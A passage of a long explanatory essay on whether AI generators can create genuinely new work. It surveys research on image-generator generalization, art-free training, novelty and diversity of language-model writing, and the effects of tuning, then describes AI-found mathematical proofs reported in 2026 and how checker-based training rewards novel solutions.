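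Diffusion models also became less reliable when their labels were vague or incomplete. In tests with simple shapes, Farid and colleagues replaced exact hues with broad labels such as "red", and the models then failed to produce some unseen combinations. They failed on more when the researchers also left out each label one time in ten. Captions on the web presumably leave out far more. The researchers suggest that a large and varied training set can make up for poor labels, because it lets a model work out the missing features from the pictures.

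In theory, a generator could go much further than any of these. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (Aragam, Lyu and Yang, 2026) considers data produced by several hidden factors, such as colour and size. A model trains on one ordinary collection, plus one collection for each factor in which only that factor is shifted. If the average values of two factors are (0, 0), (*a*, 0) and (0, *a*) in the three collections, the model can learn to generate data centred on (*a*, *a*), where both factors are shifted. With 20 factors, 21 collections would be enough to cover about a million combinations of shifts. The proof also covers shifts much larger than any in training.

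The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the factors vary independently along bell curves, that there are as many factors as measurements in each example, and that training finds a nearly optimal model. A bell curve never reaches zero, so even extreme values have some chance of appearing in the training data. Real pictures are much less orderly. The theorem is good evidence that learning from examples doesn't by itself confine a generator to familiar combinations, but we can't infer much from it about how far Stable Diffusion can go.

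A trained generator may also contain the parts of a combination that it has no label for. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, tried to find these parts from a single picture of the missing combination. Their program adds different amounts of noise to the picture, then follows the model's score, which points toward more probable noisy pictures, until it reaches a peak in probability. The peaks resemble individual pictures when there is little noise and general types when there is more. The program selects the peaks that best match different parts of the original picture, combines them, and uses the result to guide the generator.

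The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, training on 120 of the 160 possible combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour. The score measured how closely the outputs resembled other pictures of the missing combination and how much of those pictures' variety they covered. The method scored 63.0 percent, where 100 percent is perfect, and 76.3 percent after some fine-tuning on its own results. Using the most similar combination from training scored only 6.5 percent.

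The method did much worse on faces. Its best score was 24.7 percent, not far above the 20.2 percent the researchers got from near copies of the starting picture. Because someone has to supply that picture, the experiment tests what a generator can represent more than what it would come up with on its own. Wang and colleagues accept that the method mainly recombines features the generator already has. They sometimes saw what looked like new features, made by blending known ones, but they leave learning new features to future work.

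### Imitating art after training on photographs

A more direct way to test whether a generator needs art is to leave art out of its training data. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on 9.11 million photographs after filtering out pictures that seemed to contain paintings, drawings or other art. They also used a text encoder trained only on text, so its training data might have included writing about Van Gogh but none of his paintings.

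Researchers then fine-tuned the generator, which had been trained on photographs, on one artist at a time, using between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists, including Monet, Picasso and Hokusai. In a study, 42 people looked at three works by an artist and chose which of two other pictures matched the style better. Of them, 76.2 percent preferred the photograph-trained generator to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a great deal of art.

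That comparison favored the photograph-trained generator, because it had just trained on the artist's paintings while Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name. When Stable Diffusion used a method that takes the style from a reference painting, participants chose the photograph-trained generator only 31.5 percent of the time. In the fairest test, both generators received the same kind of fine-tuning and restyled existing pictures, and they performed about equally well. Real paintings were still much more convincing. Participants picked the photograph-trained generator's pictures over real paintings 17.5 percent of the time, and Stable Diffusion's 11.1 percent.

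Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on more than 191 million pictures containing artwork. If a generator trained on almost no art can imitate Monet about as well after a few dozen paintings, then Crabapple's claim that image generators "could not function without" artists' work is too strong. Keeping art out of the main training set would also do little to protect a style, since anyone with a few examples could add it later.

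The filter missed some art. One of the researchers inspected 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found some kind of art in 71, which suggests roughly 65,000 such pictures in the whole collection. Most of the 71 were sculptures or logos, and none was a painting. The researchers also searched for an artificial word that would make the generator produce pictures in Van Gogh's style without changing its parameters. This worked with Stable Diffusion but not with the photograph-trained generator, which therefore probably hadn't learned Van Gogh's style from art the filter missed.

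Photographs are a subtler problem because photographers choose the composition, lighting and framing, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, and may have learned some of those choices from paintings. A collection without paintings can therefore still contain much of what painters worked out.

The photographs did affect the finished pictures. The researchers used a program to estimate which training examples most influenced an output. The top five were all Picasso paintings for a picture in Picasso's style, but they were photographs for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein. These estimates are approximate, but they fit the idea that the generator combined a style from the paintings with subjects from the photographs.

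The artist Alan Kenny let the team fine-tune the generator on eleven of his works. He thought people who knew his art would recognise it in the results. He considered the compositions weak but saw "an originality to some of the images", and he found the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting".

Even so, Kenny had supplied the style. If we count the fine-tuning examples as training data, pictures like these are new combinations of features the generator had already seen. They weaken the claim that generators need vast amounts of art, but a generator that can learn any style from a few paintings could still stagnate if nobody painted in new styles.

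### Inventing a style without art

Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, tried to produce styles that no artist had supplied. They trained their models only on photographs, which they took themselves. One network receives a photograph and decides where a simulated brush should go. Another receives only the painting and tries to reconstruct the photograph. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

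error = reconstruction error + *β* × difference between painting and photograph

where *β* sets how realistic the painting should be. The painter can use only a limited number of strokes, so it can't copy the photograph dot by dot. It has to get enough of the subject into those strokes for the other network to recover the rest, and the style is whatever way of painting achieves this. The term with *β* turned out to be necessary for colour. Without it, the painter was as likely as not to swap light and dark, because the other network could simply swap them back.

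In another procedure, the program transfers visual qualities from a second, "inspiration" photograph to the subject and then paints the result. Different inspiration photographs lead to different styles.

The experiment is good evidence that a machine-made painting style doesn't have to come from paintings in the training data. Read literally, the five-step scale might even count the pictures as changed rules, since the examples were all photographs and the trained network can paint other subjects in the same manner. But Abrahamsen and Yao themselves programmed the most important new rule, that a picture consists of brush strokes. They also decided how many strokes to allow, what made a painting good and which photographs to use as inspiration. They call the work a proof of concept and don't claim to match a human artist's sense of aesthetics.

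Other work has needed less of this guidance. *Aesthetics and neural network image representations* (2021) reports that a generator trained on realistic photographs commonly produces artistic-looking pictures when its parameters are shifted slightly from their trained values. The generator was trained without human art, but people who find its pictures artistic have probably seen a lot of it. *Still searching for an (un)stable equilibrium* (2026) explores generative networks trained without any data at all. Both approaches still require judging which of the unfamiliar pictures are worth keeping.

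### Learning from art and departing from it

An older system learned from art but was rewarded for departing from known styles. In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) used 75,753 paintings in 25 styles, from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art, to train one network to distinguish real paintings from generated pictures and to identify a painting's style. A second network generated pictures without access to the paintings, learning only from the first network's outputs. It scored highest when the first network classified a picture as art but gave each of the 25 styles the same probability, 4 percent.

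The researchers took this aim from the psychologist Colin Martindale. He argued that audiences get used to art, so artists have to keep changing it, but that they change it no more than necessary because people dislike work that is too strange.

In an online study, participants thought a human artist had made the system's pictures 53 percent of the time. They thought so 85 percent of the time for well-known Abstract Expressionist paintings and 41 percent of the time for paintings shown at the 2016 Art Basel fair. In another study, participants rated the system's pictures as slightly more novel than either group of paintings. However, the researchers had left out Art Basel paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which removed some of the best clues that a person had made them.

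Confusing a style classifier is also much easier than inventing a style. A picture halfway between Impressionism and Cubism might confuse the classifier, although it would only combine known features in a new way. And because the system scored each picture separately, nothing rewarded it for developing a consistent style that other works could follow.

A recent system, presented in *A Style is Worth One Code* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), does aim for consistent styles. It turns any number into a style that can be applied to different subjects, similar to Midjourney's style codes. The researchers first trained a program to describe the style of existing pictures as a sequence of 196 codes from a list of 1,024. A second model then learned which sequences are typical, much as a language model learns which words follow each other. To make a style, this model generates a new sequence. The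 user's number fixes the model's random choices, so anyone who uses the same number can get the same sequence.

About 10^590 sequences are possible, but most are probably not coherent styles. The model learned which ones are coherent by training on pictures that already had a style.

Liu and colleagues tested 500 numbers and compared the results with Midjourney's. Pictures made from the same number were more consistent with one another than Midjourney's were, scoring 0.60 against 0.47. The styles were slightly less varied, at 0.78 against 0.81, and the researchers suggest that their training pictures may have covered too narrow a range. The variety score compares the generated styles with one another, not with those in the training data, so a high score does not establish that any of them is new.

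### The first artists

The first people who made pictures had no pictures to learn from, so art must have begun with something other than art. This is a problem for the view that new art can come only from old art, but less so for the narrower view that new art can come only from people.

Unlike the first artists, today's artists see other artists' work throughout their lives, and Elgammal and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands how this exposure leads to new forms. Abrahamsen and Yao note that a developer can keep art out of a model's training data, but that it would be infeasible to keep a human creator from seeing art. Their network was trained without art, so in that respect it is closer to the first artists than any living painter is.

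The network still had advantages over the first artists. It started from photographs, which are already flat pictures with edges, while the first artists had to work out how to turn a scene into marks on a surface. They also had to decide what they wanted from a picture. Abrahamsen and Yao made that decision for their network by rewarding paintings from which another network could reconstruct the subject.

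## Are generated works as new and varied as human ones?

A generator can produce new works and still give most of its users similar ones. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four language models write 20,000 stories, and just over half mentioned a lighthouse. A story can consist of sentences that nobody has written before and still closely resemble many other stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper. Researchers judge newness by comparing a work with earlier ones, and variety by comparing many works with one another.

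### Are the sentences new?

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the training data. For example, "The old lighthouse hummed at dawn" contains five 2-grams. If only "lighthouse hummed" is missing from the training data, the sentence's 2-gram novelty is 20 percent. Two of its four 3-grams contain that pair, so its 3-gram novelty is at least 50 percent. Longer n-grams are more likely to be new, whether a person or a model writes them.

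Human writers reuse short phrases too, so the figure means little without human text for comparison. McCoy and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compared text from the language models of the time with human text held back from training. In one collection, 6 percent of the two-word sequences in the human text were new, against 2 to 3 percent in the models' text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31 percent and 17 to 22 percent. For sequences of more than six words, the models' text had a higher share of new sequences than the human text.

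*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill et al., 2024) found nearly the opposite with a later model, Pythia 12B. Sequences of more than four words were new less often in the model's text than in human text, while shorter sequences were new slightly more often. Larger models also wrote less novel text than smaller ones. The choice of human text may explain part of the disagreement. Merrill and colleagues first used documents held back from training, but a quarter of these shared a 50-token sequence with the training data, which made human writing look less new than it was. They switched to documents written after the training data was collected.

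Neither result shows whether the new sequences were any good. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge this. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from the New Yorker and 50 that two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, had written from summaries of the same passages, and judged short expressions one at a time. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original and thought it made sense both on its own and in context.

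Expressions with rarer word sequences were more likely to be judged creative, but rarity was a poor guide. In the quarter of expressions with the rarest sequences, about 91 percent of the ratings were not "creative", although a high figure was likely because the writers found only about 7 percent of all expressions original. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of the expressions that somebody judged creative had word sequences more ordinary than average. "Even when you're here, you're not here", from one of the human stories, uses very common phrases, but a reader admired how it conveyed the narrator's emotional distance.

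In the OLMo models' text, expressions with rarer sequences were also less likely to make sense in context. Human text showed no such pattern. A smaller test of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found a similar pattern to OLMo's, but the evidence was too weak to be conclusive. In one GPT-5 passage, a character says blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which a reader marked as not fitting the passage.

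Rare word sequences are often nonsense. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and very few of them mean anything. A novelist who breaks a familiar pattern usually has a reason that comes from the scene, but a language model's unlikely word may have come up by chance, and the model then has to continue from it.

The odds that a writer would judge an expression creative were about half as high for the models as for the human authors. The odds ratio was 0.50 for OLMo, 0.59 for OLMo-2, 0.51 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for Claude 4.1, although the GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 figures come from only five passages each. The models were compared with New Yorker authors, who are very good writers, so the result doesn't show that the models fall short of most people.

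### Do different users get different works?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested variety by giving 100 requests with no single right answer to more than 70 language models and collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 1 for paraphrases and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

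Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river. Two Alibaba models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

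In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study with 15 mostly newer models. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, and 80.5 percent of the metaphors about time involved a river, so the problem persisted in newer models. But they argue that the original study overstated the sameness. Its only baseline was the similarity between answers to different requests, which is typically about 0.11. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief score about 0.7 because they share a subject, length and tone.

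Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

They also object that nobody had asked people for the same metaphors. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people might do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

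*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares human and generated stories written from the same 44 prompts, taken from a Reddit writing forum. The human stories were posted before later contributors had much chance to read earlier ones. The generated stories came from ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A judge read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

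People judged 100 of these comparisons. When a model had written the first story and the choice was between a story by another model and one by a person, they picked the other model's story as the closer match 91 percent of the time. An automated method, which agreed with the human judges 82 percent of the time, extended the test to 53,240 comparisons. For most models, it picked a second story by the same model over the alternative in 80 to 90 percent of comparisons. When a person had written the first story, it picked a second human story over a model's only 30.8 percent of the time.

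Each model is a single author, while the human stories came from many people. That may explain why one model's stories resemble each other, as a novelist's presumably do, but it doesn't explain why different models' stories were so alike, or why human stories were usually closer to a model's story than to each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models write something close to an average story, which would be like the centre of a town, nearer to most of the houses than the houses are to one another. This gives some support to Chiang's complaint that programs fill in a writer's missing choices with averages, at least for plots.

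The lighthouse stories are an extreme case, because Hamilton and Mimno asked for "a story" without specifying a subject. At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56 percent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". All four models were small, but Hamilton and Mimno saw similar patterns in larger models and with more detailed requests.

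### What happens when people use generators?

Most people who publish generated work choose the subject and decide what to keep, which could restore some variety. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which some writers could get ideas for a short story from a language model. Readers rated those stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among the less creative writers. But the stories were more alike than those by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the model but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

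Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee found that among artists who adopted image generators, the novelty of their most novel works rose over time while the average novelty fell, according to a summary in Boston University's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025). Novelty here meant the subjects of the pictures and how those subjects were related, not style.

*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), a follow-up, suggests that artists who adopt generators contribute more new works mostly because they make more works overall. Zhou, Lee and Gu compared adopters with similar artists who did not use generators, drawing on data from 31,076 digital artists between August 2021 and December 2023. They described each picture's subject in words, turned the descriptions into embeddings and drew a convex hull around them. They counted works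 at the corners of the hull as new. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released in late 2022, adopters as a group contributed more new works than the other artists, but a smaller share of the adopters' output was new.

For example, an artist might go from making ten pictures a month, one of them new, to making forty, two of them new. The number of new works doubles while the rate falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that generators helped artists find new subjects except by letting them make more attempts. New works did become more evenly spread among the adopters. The share made by the most productive tenth fell from nearly 35 percent before generators arrived to about 23 percent by the end of 2023.

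The two kinds of study may have had different results because the writers took ideas from the model, while the artists could bring their own ideas and leave the drawing to it. The hull is also a generous measure, since a picture with an unusual subject can extend it whether or not the picture is any good. Even so, the artists' results are evidence against the view that generators always make people's work less varied.

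With nobody choosing, images narrow quickly. The experiment that connected an image generator to a captioning program appears in full in Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. They started from 100 prompts selected to be as unlike each other as possible, and ran each at seven levels of randomness, which made 700 runs of 100 steps. The final captions fell into about twelve groups, including gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and, once again, lighthouses. More randomness made the images change more from step to step but led to much the same themes. (The sorting method always produces groups, so twelve is a rough summary and not a count of the only possible endings.)

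Hintze and colleagues also tried all sixteen pairings of four image generators and four captioning programs, and each pairing drifted to common themes. The choice of captioning program explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2 percent. One plausible reason is that a caption leaves out most of a picture, and the generator fills the gaps with something typical. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed with chains of volunteers that people who pass on stories or drawings from memory also drift towards what they expect.

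### Does the sameness come from the training data or from later tuning?

A base model is a language model that its developers have not yet tuned. They typically tune it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for good results. Human preferences often determine which answer counts as better, so this tuning is an obvious possible cause of any lack of variety in the model's output.

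Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer has published the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per request and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

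| Stage | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Better and worse answers | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards for good results | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The largest loss therefore came before any training on preferences. Its size also depended on the training examples. The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range. Instruct's first stage started from the Think version that had already lost 62 percent of its variety, and recovered some of it. Versions trained with rewards directly from the base model kept 93 percent of their variety on average.

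Tuning made the stories less varied, but a language model acting as judge preferred the fully tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. Sixteen stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while sixteen from a tuned model were about as varied as 2.6. The wording became more varied even as the meaning narrowed, so a count of new n-grams could have suggested that tuning improved both quality and variety. The versions trained only on rewards kept nearly all their variety in stories, but the judge did not prefer their stories to the base model's.

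*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the loss of variety to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar-sounding text. If raters favour the more conventional of two good stories, training a model on their choices will make it more likely to write conventional stories.

Tuning also seems to contribute a lot to the lighthouse stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in them as in a collection of contemporary novels, and was also rare in Olmo 3's original training data. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the material used to tune Olmo 3, but only 3,053 contained any of the eleven words. The share of stories that did rose from 3.0 percent in the example answers to 8.0 percent in the next stage and 10.9 percent in the last. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that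 tuning teaches models to avoid both, which would make harmless characters such as the lighthouse keeper more common.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, which included the metaphor "time is a sandwich" but never compared time to a river. When asked for 100 metaphors about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48 of them. The model learned to use the sandwich metaphor only after the training set included five to seven copies of it. Even without fine-tuning, the base model chose a river in 87 percent of cases when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help."

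Without that phrase, the same base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. The original training data seem to have given it one strong association, between time and rivers, and many weaker ones, and the helpful tone made it favor the strong one. The experiment covered only five subjects and used a very small tuning set, but its result fits *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), which found that larger models are less varied than smaller ones after tuning but not before. The paper also found that more tuning examples meant less variety.

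Most of the measured loss of variety thus happens during tuning, although the ideas a model repeats most can come from the original human text. Nobody has worked out how much each contributes in general, and the river and lighthouse examples suggest that the proportions vary from one request to the next.

### Can variety be restored?

Making a program's choice of tokens more random, usually by raising a setting called temperature, does not always make its output much more varied. If one option is *e*^g times as likely as another at the normal temperature of 1, it is *e*^(g/T) times as likely at temperature *T*. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports values of *g* above 14 in some cases where every option should have been equally likely. A *g* of 14 makes one option about 1.2 million times as likely as another, and doubling the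 temperature would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely. The models gave the same option in more than 94 percent of attempts.

Stories respond in much the same way. When Thennal D K and Hatzel raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, only the stories from the Olmo 3 version tuned solely on example answers became noticeably more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a token selection method meant to increase variety, and found that 61.2 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because the min-p developers' own tests with human raters do not show that min-p increases variety.

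Better prompts reduce repetition somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable metaphors fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. In a tougher test, Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier models' stories and asked for one as different as possible. The resulting stories were still much more like each other than like human stories.

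Verbalized sampling is a less direct method. The user asks for five jokes, for example, and the probability of each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The method relies on the fact that a tuned model can often describe a range of answers that it would hardly ever produce if asked for one at a time.

Developers can also change how a model is trained. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce outputs that are too varied for a given task, and that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the target whether its outputs start out too similar or too varied. Sameness in language models is therefore avoidable. But developers need a varied set of examples to set the target, and for stories, the most varied sets available still seem to be written by people.

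## Can language models discover things absent from their training data?

Language models usually write similar stories, but they may be capable of much better work. One way to test their limits is to ask for something that nobody has written, in a subject where a program can check the answer. A proof of an open mathematical problem meets both conditions, because the model can't have copied a proof that nobody had written, and a single wrong step makes the proof fail.

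The test can fail because a forgotten journal article may already contain the solution to a minor problem. This is much less likely for a problem that a whole field has been working on, like those that AI solved in late 2026. A model can also use theorems and methods from its training data, so it matters how much the model added to them.

### A hypothesis that turned out to be false

A host might choose guests under rules such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". Each rule has three parts, and a guest list satisfies the rule if it satisfies at least one of them. Deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the rules is a problem known as 3-SAT. Trying every list would solve it, but *n* possible guests allow 2^*n* lists. Ten guests allow 1,024 lists, and fifty allow more than a quadrillion.

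In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that no method can avoid this kind of growth. More exactly, there is a constant *c* above zero such that every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the hardest cases. The constant could be small. If *c* were 0.01, this minimum would double only with every hundred extra guests.

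In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved the hypothesis false by finding methods that get below any such limit. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the details of OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from constants and less important factors, the number of steps grows as 2 to the power of

*n* × log(log *n*) / √(log *n*)

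Dividing this exponent by *n* leaves log(log *n*) / √(log *n*), which plays the role of *c* but shrinks extremely slowly towards zero as *n* grows. With base-2 logarithms and no constants, it is 0.66 when *n* is 2^100 and still 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem, so the method is useless in practice, but people did gain knowledge from it. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had relied on the hypothesis and now need new proofs, though Fortnow points out that the results may still be true.

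OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the intended one. Szeider also examined the statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

People had posed the problem and produced the earlier mathematics that the models learned from, but they played a small part in finding the answer. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", in 14 million tokens of output, or about ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. According to a label on the paper, humans understand "some parts" of it.

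Other researchers soon began to close that gap. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that gave up some speed for simplicity, and by late November *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) had pointed to another simpler refutation.

The two models' finding that the hypothesis was false is hard to explain as imitation. Much of what people had written about it assumed it was true, so a model that produced only the typical continuation of such papers would have assumed the same.

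The models may still have found their results by combining known mathematics. Anthropic's finished paper lists 92 references, including work on the complexity of 3-SAT and several texts on the octonions, a number system with eight dimensions, though the list is only a rough guide to what the model drew on. Two companies' models also found similar results independently in the same month, which suggests that the answer could by then be found using existing mathematics, although people had access to the same mathematics.

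### The cheapest network

The second result concerns the problem of connecting places at the lowest total cost. Suppose cables between four towns would cost 1 for A–B, 2 for B–C, 3 for A–C, 4 for C–D and 5 for B–D. A simple method considers the links from cheapest to most expensive and builds each one that joins places not yet connected. It builds A–B and B–C, skips A–C because those towns are already connected through B, and then builds C–D, for a total of 7. This cheapest set of links is called a minimum spanning tree.

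Sorting the links by cost slows this method down. Sorting a million links takes about twenty comparisons per link, and that number rises as the network grows. Computer scientists wanted a linear-time algorithm, in which the work per link stays below a fixed limit however large the network is.

For decades, researchers didn't know whether a linear-time method could avoid random choices and only compare costs, though they had come very close. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* describes a linear-time method by Karger, Klein and Tarjan that makes random choices, and one by Chazelle that makes none but takes slightly more than linear time. The extra factor in Chazelle's method grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network that could exist. Another method runs in linear time without random choices, but it works with the digits of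 the costs instead of just comparing them.

Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) settled the question in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They then verified, simplified and clarified the proof. Aaronson adds that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

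People may already have had an algorithm this fast. Pettie and Ramachandran had designed one that is as fast as any comparison-based method can be, apart from a constant factor, but nobody could work out how fast that was. If the new algorithm also uses only comparisons, as the open question required, Pettie and Ramachandran's must run in linear time too.

### Old techniques and strange new objects

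A sceptic could still call these proofs recombinations of existing theorems and proof techniques. One result from November 2026 fits that description fairly well. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

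Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. According to Aaronson, both proofs seem to use a "highly nontrivial" kind of compression and end with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation constructs something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to show that some infinities are larger than others. The models' proofs bypass Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that people had developed for this kind of question.

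The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks less familiar. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. If it is true, no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from those where hardly any can, unless a whole class of famously hard problems also has efficient solutions. Proofs in this area often use codes, which represent information with enough redundancy that checking a few places can reveal an error.

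Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for much of her career. In messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that OpenAI's proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", different from both the long code and the short code that specialists use. She also thought a more natural proof might exist. She sent these first impressions on the night of the release, and complained that the paper was barely readable without AI help. Still, she knew the existing codes well and did not recognise this one as a mixture of them.

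On the five-step scale, all these proofs are at least unseen combinations of known features. The new code is harder to place because it had no counterpart among the examples she knew, while the proof still follows the rules of mathematics.

### How a checker rewards work that nobody wrote

A language model trained by imitation learns to predict what somebody wrote next, so even a better step than the author's counts as an error in training.

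Training on checked results uses a different standard. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase the average reward:

average reward = sum of (probability of each output × its reward)

No human solution appears in this formula. An output can earn the full reward even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

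Suppose a model tries a familiar approach 99 percent of the time, and it never works. The other 1 percent of the time, the model tries an odd approach, which works once in ten attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 will use the odd approach and about ten will succeed. All ten successes use the approach that imitation made rare, so training on them makes it more common. If the model then used it half the time, the next 10,000 attempts would yield about 500 successes.

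A checker also helps during a search, without changing the model's parameters. If a proof needs twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt will succeed about once in a million times. If a program checks each step and the model retries only the failures, it will need about forty tries at individual steps. Real proofs are harder, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. Claude produced ten million words before arriving at its 3-SAT algorithm, which suggests how much text a search can take.

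This training works only if some attempts succeed, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. The model needs enough skill to succeed occasionally, or easier problems to start with. Human mathematics supplied that starting skill. Once a model has it, the model can produce new material itself, so the second premise of the critics' argument, that new material must come from people, is false for mathematics.

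### What this implies for art

Art has no equivalent of Lean, which can verify that a proof is correct even if experts find it ugly. Developers have tried substitutes, such as Abrahamsen and Yao's reconstruction test and Elgammal's reward for pictures that fit no known style. Both could reward pictures unlike any in the training data, but passing those tests didn't make a picture good.

An alternative is to train a program on people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward. Such a program is least reliable for the most unusual pictures because it learned from ratings of more familiar ones. A program trained on the tastes of 1906 would probably have given early Cubism a low score. Ratings of text can also push language models towards conventional stories.

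Programs can check some parts of art, such as the metre of a sonnet, the perspective in a drawing, or the harmony in a classical piece. Training a generator to pass these checks should make it better at working within a style, but it would also discourage originality that breaks the rules. Traditional harmony teaching forbids parallel fifths, for example, but Debussy used them freely.

The mathematical results show that learning from human examples doesn't by itself prevent a language model from producing something those examples lacked. They don't show that a generator could recognise a worthwhile new style, but people could make that judgement by choosing among unfamiliar pictures, as users of Sims's program did. Generators would then depend on human taste, but not necessarily on new human paintings.

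Mathematicians make a similar choice when they decide what to prove. Lean would verify any number of correct but pointless theorems. The problems that the models solved in 2026 already mattered to people, so it was mostly clear beforehand that solutions would be worth having.

### Models trained only on old text

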